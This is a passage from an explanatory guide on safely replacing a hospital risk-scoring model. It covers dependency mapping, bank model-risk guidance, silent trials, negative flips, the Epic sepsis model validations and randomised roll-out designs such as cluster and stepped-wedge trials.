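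The stakeholder cascade concerns who controls each part. Suppose an outside firm supplies the invented group's sepsis model, the group's computing department runs the alerts, and each hospital sets its own staffing rules. If sepsis warnings double, the firm sees that its input has changed and the wards see more warnings, but perhaps nobody sees the whole path. Neumann and Singh argue that this makes it hard to establish who contributed to a harm and who should repair it. The map should therefore list the person who owns each link and the person who can switch it off.

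Neumann and Singh give three reasons why such a supply chain is hard to examine, and each causes a different problem for a map drawn once. First, supply chains are often non-modular, meaning that nobody can predict how the parts will affect one another by examining each part alone. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with a blended soup, whose ingredients can't be removed one at a time as they could from a salad. A map of a non-modular system may show every connection and still give little idea of their joint effect. Second, the chains are opaque. Each organisation sees mainly the parts it manages, so some connections will be missing from the map. Third, the chains are dynamic, so the path differs from case to case. For example, a content filter may send one message to a review service and let the next one through.

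This argument is most convincing for systems built around language models, which are Neumann and Singh's main subject. It is less convincing for the hospital score, which is a single number that most of its dependents use in a fixed way, so a map drawn in March should still be mostly right in May. Where paths vary, Neumann and Singh recommend tracing data as the system runs, which would give the team a record of the path each case took.

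Published audits seldom trace such paths. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings or with other AI systems. Of 4,259 documents, 58 qualified, and about two-thirds of these proposed a method without applying an existing one. While 69% dealt with technical performance, only about 10% dealt with compatibility, which includes whether the connections between components work properly. Some measured a model's accuracy and presented it as the performance of the whole system.

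The gap was widest where one AI system feeds another. Auditors usually assessed the supplier's model and the customer's application separately, and the two parties rarely worked together to trace the whole chain. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed how outside suppliers were involved. Davis and colleagues searched the literature in late 2024, and organisations may do more than they publish, so these figures are indirect evidence of what hospitals or banks do today. They suggest that a team looking for a tested way to map dependents will find few to copy.

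### What bank supervisors ask

Banks have long connected models in chains. One model may estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and another may use that estimate to calculate how much capital the bank needs. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

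The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) says that banks testing a model should evaluate how its results affect other models that use them as inputs. Banks should also consider the combined risk of their models, because models may interact, depend on one another or share the same data and assumptions. To support this, a bank should keep one inventory of models for the whole firm. The agencies thought it useful for the inventory to list each model's inputs, any other models among its components, its outputs and their intended use.

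Someone mapping dependencies can use such an inventory to find the models that depend on a risk score, by searching for the score among the inputs of every other model. The inventory will not cover everything. Spreadsheets and improvised databases that users build for themselves are a likely gap, because they can use the score without anyone declaring it. The FDIC text also warns that these tools are particularly prone to model risk.

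On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still covers interactions and dependencies among models, but its passage on testing no longer includes the instruction to evaluate the effect on other models. It describes the inventory only as holding enough information to understand the risks of models individually and together. The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, fixed rules without a statistical basis, and generative and agentic AI. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

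The 2011 text is the better checklist for drawing a map. Under the 2026 definition, the invented group's ward alerts would not count as a model, because they only compare the score with a set value. A map limited to models would therefore leave them out, even though calling a nurse to a bedside is one of the most direct uses of the score.

The OCC published a separate framework on generative and agentic AI for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors that examiners may consider, including the consequences of an action, whether it is reversible, and how much the system may do without approval. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The framework contains no new requirements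 for banks. In June, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, examiners were already asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to explain their exposure to subcontractors. None of these documents contains evidence that banks with better maps have fewer failures, though it is hard to see how a bank could judge interactions between models without a map.

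### Ranking the dependents

A map may have dozens of entries, and no team can watch them all equally closely. The group can rank them by asking how severe the worst plausible harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, whether the dependent uses capacity that other patients also need, whether existing records would show the harm, and how long the lag is.

The table below ranks harms by severity first. Among equally severe harms, the least reversible ranks highest, then the one with the most shared capacity, then the one that is hardest to observe. Lag only breaks any remaining tie, because it mainly affects when to measure something. The table doesn't score each answer from 1 to 3 and add the scores, because a short lag could then offset a death. The entries are invented, and in a real group clinicians and bed managers should make these judgements along with engineers.

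| Rank and dependent (invented example) | Severity of harm | Reversibility | Shared capacity | Observability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intensive-care bed allocation | High: a patient without a bed may die | Low | High: beds here and at nearby hospitals | Low: no record connects the displaced patient with the score | Hours to days |
| 2. Transfers between hospitals | High: a patient may deteriorate on the way | Low | High: ambulances and beds elsewhere | Medium: the outcome is in another hospital's records | Hours to days |
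| 3. Ward alerts | High: staff may miss a deterioration | Low | Medium: nurses' time on one ward | Medium: the log has the alerts but not the patients who waited | Minutes to hours; weeks for changes of habit |
| 4. Sepsis model | High: treatment may start late | Low | Low | High: engineers can rerun it with the old score | Hours to days |
| 5. Training records | High: next year's model may miss patients | Medium: developers can correct for treatment if they have a record of it | Low | Low | A year or more |
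| 6. Nurse staffing | Medium: a ward may be short of staff for a shift | High: managers can call in more staff | Medium: nurses whom other wards need | High: rotas and staffing reports | Days to weeks |

The top row changes what the trial has to measure. Suppose the extra alert each day at a pilot hospital leads to one extra intensive-care admission every ten days, and each of these patients stays four days. They then occupy an average of 0.4 of a bed (0.1 admissions a day × 4 days). Staff at a hospital with ten intensive-care beds may hardly notice, particularly if a neighbouring hospital has room. Once all 40 hospitals use the new score, the same effect takes up 16 beds across the group, and neighbouring hospitals have less room for extra patients. The trial therefore has to count every patient who needed an intensive-care bed, including those who went elsewhere, whichever score was used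 for them.

For transfers, the group has to join the records of the sending and receiving hospitals, because neither set covers the whole transfer. For ward alerts, it needs to know how long patients without an alert wait for a nurse. The alert log doesn't include these waits, so someone has to arrange to record them before the pilot begins.

The sepsis model ranks fourth even though a late diagnosis can kill, because it uses little shared capacity and engineers can observe its behaviour directly. They can answer most of the question using stored patient records before release, so the trial only has to check that the number of warnings matches the test. The training records affect next year's model, and a trial of a few months can't show how that model will perform. The group must still store each patient's score and whether staff acted on it from the first day, because nobody can reliably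 reconstruct that information a year later. Nurse staffing comes last, and the reports that managers already receive are probably enough.

### What the map will still miss

Dependents in other organisations are the hardest to find, since the hospital group can't search their logs or interview their staff at will. For example, a discharge letter that quotes the score may influence whether a nursing home accepts the patient. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 of its downstream accounts. Anthropic probably could not have named those accounts. The hospital group can at least notify every outside body that it knows receives the score, and attach the model's version to each score it sends out so that a recipient nobody has warned can see that the model has changed.

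People who copy the score by hand leave no electronic trail either, and some don't even write it down. A doctor may have learned from experience that a score above 20 means trouble, but that threshold suits the old model. The group has to decide whether the new score should keep the old name. If it does, connected programs will go on working, but the doctor may not realise that 20 now means something else. A new name makes the change obvious to her but stops any program that looks for the old one, including programs the group didn't know about. This is another interruption, so the group should prepare for it in the same way.

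AI agents add another difficulty because they choose their own steps and tools as they work. Neumann and Singh point out that an agent may search for an API during a task and select one that nobody specified in advance. Suppose the invented group introduces an agent that writes handover notes for the next shift. It might look up the risk score for one patient and not for another, and an update to the agent could change how often it does so. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports a similar concern among bank supervisors, that checking a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or outside suppliers can change its behaviour.

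A map can list the tools an agent has permission to use, but not the ones it will choose. The group should therefore give each agent its own API key, limit its permissions, and record every request together with the patient and the task. Even this record shows only that the agent fetched the score. To find out whether the score affected the note, engineers have to run the same task several times each with the old score and the new one, because an agent's notes can differ between runs even when nothing has changed.

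## Running the new model silently on live inputs

Once the hospital group has drawn its map, it can run the new score on today's patients while every ward keeps using the old one. This is a shadow run, usually called a silent trial in medicine. Unlike the simulated deployments described earlier, it uses live inputs, with that morning's missing blood tests and that week's mix of patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends this step because the records used to train a model may not reflect the patients and working conditions it will encounter.

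### How to run one

Engineers first arrange for the new model to receive an identical copy of each patient's data whenever the old model receives it. If the new model looked the patient up for itself a minute later, a blood result might have arrived in the meantime, and the scores could differ because of that result rather than the models. Before the new model is connected, it helps to send the copies to a second installation of the old model for a day or two. If its scores don't match the live ones exactly, there is a fault in the copying.

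Next, the engineers block every write and side effect. The new model must not save its score in the patient's record, call a nurse or pass anything to the live sepsis model. Where a program waits for confirmation that a message has gone out, the engineers supply a fake confirmation. They also restrict access to the log, so that other systems don't start using the new score without their knowledge before its release. The new model should run on its own machines, since its extra queries could slow down the laboratory database for everyone.

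For each patient, the log needs both scores, the time, the inputs, the version of each model, whether each score would have raised an alert, and what staff did. The version matters because a supplier can change a model during the run. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that such an update can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the product's own code.

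Days or weeks later, the team matches the model's scores to outcomes. It has to choose an outcome that depends as little as possible on people's decisions, which is difficult in medicine. *The silent trial* describes a model that reads ultrasound images to detect a blocked kidney. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, but surgery also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes.

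Clinicians then review the cases in which the two models disagreed, preferably without knowing which model gave which score. The group must decide in advance what a reviewer should do if she finds that a patient flagged only by the new model is in danger. She will rightly treat the patient, but the run is then no longer silent for that case. Reviewing charts after discharge avoids most of these situations.

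### Shadowing the dependents

The engineers can also run copies of the dependents on the new score while the live versions keep using the old one. Comparing each copy's output with the live version's shows how the new score affects that dependent. For example, the engineers can count how often the ward-alert program would have called a nurse and how many more warnings the sepsis model would have given.

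Technical faults tend to appear in the first few days. One hospital may send temperatures in Fahrenheit when the stored records were in Celsius, or the new model may take ten minutes to produce a score on a busy Monday morning. After a week or two, the team can compare the distributions of old and new scores at each hospital and count the patients who cross each alert value.

Some dependents can only partly be tested this way. Suppose the copy of the bed-allocation program gives the last intensive-care bed to Mr Adams, while the live program gives it to Mrs Brown. An hour later Mrs Brown is in the bed, and the copy has to start again from there. It can therefore show the first decision that would have changed, but not the ambulance journey or the shortage at the next hospital that might have followed. Nobody can copy the transfer coordinator. A shadow run shows how many extra alerts a ward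 would receive, but not whether the nurses would answer them.

### Cases the old model got right

Logging both models' scores for the same patient lets evaluators find negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose that accuracy in the invented group rises from 90% to 92%. From those two figures alone, the share of newly misjudged patients could be anything from 0% to 8%. At 8%, the new model would correct all the old model's errors and make an entirely new set of its own.

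Suppose the log shows that the new model misjudges 3% of cases that the old model got right, and correctly judges 5% that the old model got wrong. With 2,000 patients a day, 60 are newly misjudged and 100 are newly judged correctly. The new model therefore judges 40 more patients correctly each day, but the two models disagree about 160.

| Patients a day on whom the models disagree (invented example) | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not deteriorate |
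|---|---|---|
| Only the new score raises an alert | 52, newly right | 48, newly wrong |
| Only the old score raised an alert | 12, newly wrong | 48, newly right |

The new score catches 40 more deteriorations a day and causes no more false alarms in total, so the group would probably want it. But it also misses 12 patients a day whom the old score would have caught. Those 12 deserve the closest review, particularly if they have something in common, such as kidney disease. Staff may have learned over the years to rely on the score for kidney patients, and they would have no reason to stop when the score changes.

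Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips in image classifiers. Replacing a small network (ResNet-18) with a larger one (ResNet-50) cut the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, yet 4.89% of all images flipped from right to wrong. Flips occur even when accuracy doesn't improve. Two versions of the same network, trained from different random starting points, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the images.

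*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a paper on language models, divides the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right instead of by all cases. By that definition, the rate in the invented example is 3.3% (60 of 1,800) and the 4.89% for photographs becomes about 7%, so anyone comparing published rates has to check the denominator.

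Newer models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. New versions lost correct judgements at a rate of 6.7% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 22.6% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.0. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. Rolling back will therefore also create negative flips for users who have got used to the new model.

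Developers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network for departing from the old one's output, with a heavier penalty on images that the old one had classified correctly. This cut the flips from 4.89% to 2.90% of images but raised the new network's error rate from 25.85% to 26.32%. For a model with many dependents, the reduction in flips may justify the extra errors. Predicting which cases will flip is harder. In the same study, the networks' predictions tended to be uncertain for flipped images, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate those images from the rest. Reviewers therefore can't check only the patients whose new scores are uncertain.

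### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

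The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. It gave alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the stays with alerts, about one in eight, involved sepsis. On the ranking measure used for SPARRA, the model reached only 0.63. It also gave doctors little new information, since it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in good time. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, staff who reassessed patients each time the score passed 6 would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours.

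Epic disputed the conclusions, saying that the researchers had set a low alert value, which produces more false alarms. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The objection about the alert value is only partly convincing, because the figure of 0.63 doesn't depend on any single alert value. Different definitions of sepsis probably explain some of the disagreement. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan calculation needs only logged scores and later outcomes, so a hospital could make it during a shadow run, before nurses see any alerts.

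That calculation has to account for the order of events. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that some of the model's input data was later suspected of reflecting what doctors already believed. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they think a patient may have sepsis, so a score that rises afterwards is accurate but too late to help. A fair test counts only the scores from before the first of these orders.

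Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 on a ranking measure, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It still did better when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had recognised the sepsis. But staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

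The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or almost none. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first.

The researchers did a shadow run in reverse, in which the new version raised the alerts and the old one continued silently. They write that both versions would ideally have been silent, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt both, and this feedback would make the version that raised it look more accurate. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring.

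In the invented group the bias would run the other way, because the outcome is a deterioration that staff can prevent. Suppose that 100 patients have an alert only from the old score and another 100 only from the new one, and that 20 in each set would deteriorate without treatment. Staff see the old score's alerts and treat those patients, which halves the number who deteriorate to ten. Nobody sees the new score's alerts, so all 20 deteriorate. The new score then looks twice as accurate in the log, although the two are equally good. If the group instead counts treatment as a sign that an alert was right, the old score will look better than it is. The group should calculate the result both ways and be wary if the new score does better only when deterioration alone is counted.

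### Silent trials in health care

Silent trials are now fairly common in hospitals, though their quality varies. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that described a silent trial. Most reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians had found in the same patients, and the articles included relatively little on how people would work with the model. They also used different names for this kind of trial.

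No formal guidelines for silent trials in health care existed when the review was written. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is preparing some (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*). McCradden, who leads the project, says she would like silent trials to become mandatory (University of Adelaide, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*).

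Some evidence on how long to run a silent evaluation comes from models that predict deterioration, the kind the invented group is replacing. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. Every team that reported fewer deaths had run a small live trial, usually for about ten months, and three-quarters of those teams had run a silent evaluation first. This doesn't show that silent evaluation saves lives, because there were so few teams and careful teams may run both kinds of test and also build better models. *AI as an intervention* limits the role of a silent trial to measuring how the model behaves in new conditions and how well it predicts some nearby outcome.

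### A parallel run at a humanitarian organisation

A shadow run can also change the plan for release. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (Abilov, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Insecurity Insight, an organisation that finds news reports of violence affecting aid, health care and schools. A model picks out articles that look relevant, and a small staff of experts reviews them. The developers replaced the model and at the same time added GDELT, a very large multilingual news database. Before release, they ran the new system beside the old one for two weeks and had people label a sample of 1,000 live GDELT articles.

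The organisation originally wanted the model to find at least 85% of relevant articles. For English, the parallel run showed that this setting would raise the number of articles to review from 46 a week to 951, about 20 times as many. Nearly 90% of those came from GDELT, but even the existing sources would have produced 101. After seeing these figures, the organisation asked instead that at least 90% of the articles sent to its staff be relevant. The developers therefore raised the threshold from 0.184 to about 0.95, which cut the expected number to 367 a week, eight times the old number. But at the new threshold the model would find only 41% of relevant articles according to one table in the paper, and 33% according to another.

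It seems to have been the right choice for a small staff. Four months after release, reviewers were finding 154 relevant articles a week across all languages, compared with 43 before. The model was marking 496 articles a week as relevant, but staff labelled only 171, so they apparently left about two-thirds of the queue unread. The parallel run gave quite a good forecast of the queue's length but could not show how much of the queue people would read.

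For English articles about food security, the model's F1 score fell from 0.679 in the offline test to 0.014 on the live data. F1 combines the share of relevant articles the model finds with the share of its selections that are right. Abilov and colleagues examined the articles and found that reviewers, working from unclear instructions, had left out many of the labels. A team whose shadow run gives a terrible result should check a sample of the outcomes by hand before blaming the model.

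### When to move on

Before the shadow run starts, the group should write down its conditions for ending it, or the group will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. The conditions below are for a four-week run in the invented example.

| What to check | Condition for starting a pilot (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Inputs | At every hospital, the new model scores at least 99.5% of the patients whom the old one scores |
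| Load | Scores arrive within one minute, even in the busiest hour |
| Side effects | The new model has written nothing outside its own log |
| Dependents | A copy of every automated dependent on the map has run on the new score, and its owner has accepted the change |
| Alerts | No ward would receive more alerts than its senior nurse thinks the staff can answer |
| Outcomes | The team knows the outcome for at least 95% of patients |
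| Negative flips | Clinicians have reviewed every deterioration that only the old score caught, and no group of patients has lost protection without a remedy |

At 12 patients a day, the last condition requires reading about 336 charts, which a few doctors can manage. Four weeks also covers several weekends, though a run in June will miss the influenza season. If the score fails a condition, the team fixes the fault and repeats the affected part of the run.

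The group's last task before the pilot is to write down what the shadow run predicts for each hospital, such as one extra alert a day. If the first hospital then gets five extra a day, and its mix of patients hasn't changed, the most likely explanation is that people have started doing something differently.

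## Choosing who gets the model first

After a successful shadow run, some staff in the hospital group have to start acting on the new score. The group can introduce it patient by patient, with a coin toss at each admission, or by whole wards, hospitals, regions or weeks. This choice of unit determines which effects the group can measure, and a poor choice can make a worthless model look good.

### The unit

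Assigning patients individually gives the most units, and with thousands of patients on each score, the differences between the two groups mostly even out. But patients on the same ward share nurses. When a nurse goes to one bed because of the new score, other patients wait, including some still on the old score. Nurses may also learn from the new score which signs matter and start looking for them in everyone. And they have to work with two scores on which the same number means different things.

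Researchers can instead give the model to some staff and not others. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, and compares patients whose clinicians had a language-model assistant with patients whose clinicians did not. Clinicians don't have to switch between two ways of working, though colleagues can still pass on what they learn.

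The table below gives the options for the invented group, on the assumption that each hospital has ten wards and the 40 hospitals form eight regions of five, with most patient transfers staying within a region.

| Unit (invented example) | Number available | Effects that mostly stay inside the unit | Effects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2,000 a day | The patient's own treatment | Nurses' time and habits, beds, scans |
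| Ward | 400 | Nurses' time and habits | Competition for intensive-care beds |
| Hospital | 40 | Competition for that hospital's beds | Transfers to other hospitals |
| Region | 8 | Transfers | Use of services that serve the whole group |
| Week, with every hospital on the same score | 52 a year | Use of all shared services | Queues and habits that last into the next week |

The unit should be large enough to contain whatever the patients compete for. Larger units are also fewer, so one odd unit has more influence on the result. There are only 70 ways to pick four regions out of eight, and if the influenza season is unusually bad in one region, it will affect the comparison whichever side that region is on. (How many cases and days a stage needs is a separate calculation.)

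### A gain that disappears at full exposure

A randomized trial can mislead if the new score also affects patients who are still on the old one. In an invented case, the group's intensive-care beds are always full and 4.0% of patients die under the old score. The new score is no better at identifying who needs a bed, but it gives slightly higher numbers, so its patients move up the queue. When the group randomly assigns half its patients to each score, mortality is 3.6% among patients on the new score and 4.4% among the rest. The trial therefore appears to show that the new score cuts mortality by 0.8 percentage points.

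With 1,000 patients a day on each score, 36 die in one group and 44 in the other. The total of 80 is the same as before the trial (2,000 × 4.0%), because the four patients a day who survive by getting a bed sooner are offset by four others who die because they got one later. At full roll-out, being on the new score no longer moves a patient ahead of anyone else, and 80 patients a day still die.

| Share of patients on the new score (invented example) | Mortality on the new score | Mortality on the old score | Mortality overall |
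|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| 75% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 4.0% | – | 4.0% |

A simple equation produces every figure in the table:

mortality (%) = 4.0 − 0.8Z + 0.8ρ

Z is 1 for a patient on the new score and 0 for a patient on the old one, and ρ is the share of all patients on the new score. Comparing the two halves of a trial gives the effect of Z alone, because ρ is the same for both. Full adoption changes both Z and ρ, and their effects of −0.8 and +0.8 add up to zero. The group needs to know this total effect, which is the difference between everyone having the new model and no one having it.

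Spillover can also make the trial understate the benefit. If nurses learn from the new score and take better care of all their patients, patients on the old score improve too. Vaccine trials have the same difficulty, since vaccinated people are less likely to infect their neighbours. So the group can't correct for spillover by lowering every estimate of the benefit. A new score may also pick out the patients who gain most from a bed while moving its own patients up the queue.

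### A shortage that appears late

Some spillover has no visible effect until exposure is high. In another invented case, one scan-reading service works for all 40 hospitals. Its radiologists can read 200 scans a day, and doctors order 150. The new score would prompt doctors to order 60 more a day at full exposure. At exposure x, demand is 150 + 60x, which reaches the limit of 200 when x is 50/60, or about 83%.

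The group could therefore put 33 hospitals on the new score and see no backlog, because demand would be 199.5 scans a day. A 34th hospital would raise demand to 201. With all 40, the service would fall ten scans further behind every day, and after a month 300 patients would be waiting for a result. In practice the number of scans varies from day to day, so waits would start to lengthen somewhat before 83% of hospitals had switched. But in a stage with five hospitals, average demand would be only 157.5 scans a day, and waits would barely change.

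If each hospital has its own service, the same shortage appears at once. Dividing the totals by 40 gives each service a capacity of five scans a day and a demand of 3.75, and the new score adds 1.5. A fully exposed hospital therefore orders 5.25 scans a day and has a backlog of seven after four weeks, even though only 2.5% of the group's patients are exposed. If that hospital used the new score for half its patients, it would order 4.5 scans a day and keep up. So when capacity is local, exposing one whole hospital is much more informative than spreading the same number of patients over all 40, as an ordinary canary would.

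### Assigning whole groups together

In cluster randomisation, researchers randomly assign a model version to each group, such as a hospital or region, and everyone in the group gets that version. Comparing the groups gives the total effect if spillover stays inside them, a condition statisticians call partial interference.

How much difference this makes is hard to measure, because a team normally runs an experiment only one way. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run both ways on Airbnb, where hosts advertise homes for short stays. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb charged guests a higher fee for some homes and a lower one for others. The researchers had sorted 2.6 million homes into clusters of up to about 1,000 that the same guests tended to look at. They assigned the fee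 home by home in a random quarter of the clusters, and by whole cluster in the rest.

The estimated loss from the higher fee was 0.345 bookings per home in the home-by-home comparison, but 0.277 in the comparison of clusters. Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference, 19.76% of the larger figure, to spillover. The likely mechanism resembles the competition for beds. A guest who sees two similar homes with different fees books the cheaper one, so the expensive home loses a booking and the cheaper one gains it. The home-by-home comparison counts both changes as an effect of the fee. The true bias may be greater than 20%, because some guests also choose between homes in different clusters.

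The existence of this bias is better established than its size. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, covered 4.6 million homes and put the bias at 32.6%. It also describes a second experiment, on a program that suggests prices to hosts. About 54% of the home-by-home estimate seemed to come from spillover, but the result was too uncertain to rule out zero. Many hosts ignored the suggestions, so the change had a weaker effect and the spillover was harder to detect. A risk score is also only advice. If half the staff ignore it in the pilot, a spillover may go undetected and then grow when they start to follow the score.

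Cluster randomisation makes estimates less precise, which is a bigger problem for the hospital group, with eight regions, than it was for Airbnb, with almost 6,000 clusters. Clusters also have to reflect where competition actually occurs. Holtz and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model where all the spillovers have the same sign, clustering never makes the bias worse. But clusters that are essentially random hardly reduce it, so the group should draw its regions from transfer records rather than an administrative map.

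### Varying the share, or switching by the week

The group can also measure spillover directly by varying the share of patients on the new score from region to region. In this two-stage design, researchers first set each region's share at random, then randomly choose which of its patients get the new score. In the bed example, patients on the old score have a mortality of 4.2% in regions where a quarter of patients are on the new score and 4.6% where three-quarters are. Without spillover, the two rates would differ only by chance.

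This design works only if regions don't affect each other, and it splits an already small number of regions into smaller groups. It also means that some wards would again have two scores in use. The group could avoid that by varying the number of hospitals instead, with one hospital out of five on the new score in some regions and four out of five in others.

A switchback moves everybody between the old and new scores at the same time, in a random order, so the randomized units are periods of time. It is the only one of these designs that would produce the scan backlog before permanent adoption. In a week with all 40 hospitals on the new score, the service falls 70 scans behind. The next week, on the old score, it clears them in less than two days because it can read 50 more scans a day than doctors order.

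A switchback works only if each period has little effect on the next. Holtz and colleagues warn that this fails where a market clears slowly, as on Airbnb, where guests often take days or weeks to decide. They also warn that switching can confuse users. Intensive care has the same problem of slow turnover, since a patient admitted on Sunday may still occupy the bed on Wednesday. The group could leave the first few days of each week out of the comparison, but a nurse who has stopped trusting the alerts won't start again just because the score changes on Monday. The larger objection is that a switchback puts every patient on the new score for a time, so it belongs late in a roll-out, after smaller stages have shown that the score is reasonably safe.

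### Crossing over in a random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit starts on the old system and moves to the new one at a randomly chosen time. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* describes a trial of this kind that didn't involve AI. Ten hospitals followed existing practice for 24 weeks, and then a different hospital switched to the new procedure every two weeks, in random order, until all ten had switched. Researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with the hospitals that haven't switched yet.

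This design is popular because it is close to what an organisation does in any staged roll-out. *Supported implementation of tailored hospital fall prevention interventions*, the plan for a trial on 12 wards in Sydney, gives two reasons for choosing it: the programme affects whole wards, and the team that helps staff adopt the programme can move from one group of wards to the next.

A weakness of the stepped wedge is that changes over time can be mistaken for effects of the new score. More hospitals use the score in the later weeks, so if influenza arrives as the last few switch, the score can look harmful. Analysts correct for this by using the hospitals still waiting as a comparison, but fewer remain at each step and none at the end. The comparison also makes the score look better than it is if the waiting hospitals take in patients the score has displaced. Because every hospital ends up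 on the new score, a stepped wedge easily becomes a slow launch if nobody has the authority to stop it halfway.

A stepped wedge can continue the shadow run on the wards that are still waiting for the model. Critical Care Reviews describes SCREEN, which tested an electronic sepsis alert on the wards of five hospitals by comparing it with alerts that staff could not see. Researchers can then compare patients who triggered a visible alert with patients who triggered a hidden one.

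Several teams have used the design for models like the invented score. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a review, describes how 16 American community hospitals used it to test ePNa, a program that guides pneumonia treatment in emergency departments. Among 6,848 patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower after the hospitals introduced ePNa, and clinicians used it for 67% of eligible patients. In March 2026, four Korean hospitals finished a stepped-wedge trial of a program that predicts cardiac arrest. The team expects to submit the first results in 2027, according to *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*.

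### Two trials, by ward and by practice

CONCERN is an early-warning score, like the one the invented group wants to replace. According to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the score is based on patterns in nurses' records that suggest they are watching a patient more closely. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, one of CONCERN's developers, says it would not work without the nurses' own judgement.

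Researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with the score and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Patients in the units with the score also had shorter stays.

Assigning whole units kept most nurses from working with and without the score at the same time, but it did not stop units from competing for intensive-care beds or for the doctors who respond to emergencies. If earlier warnings let some units get those beds or doctors first, part of the 0.40-point difference came from patients in other units doing worse, and that part would disappear once every unit had the score. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since earlier treatment can help a patient without taking anything from another unit. A hospital that adopts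 the score can check by counting deaths across all its units as more of them start using it.

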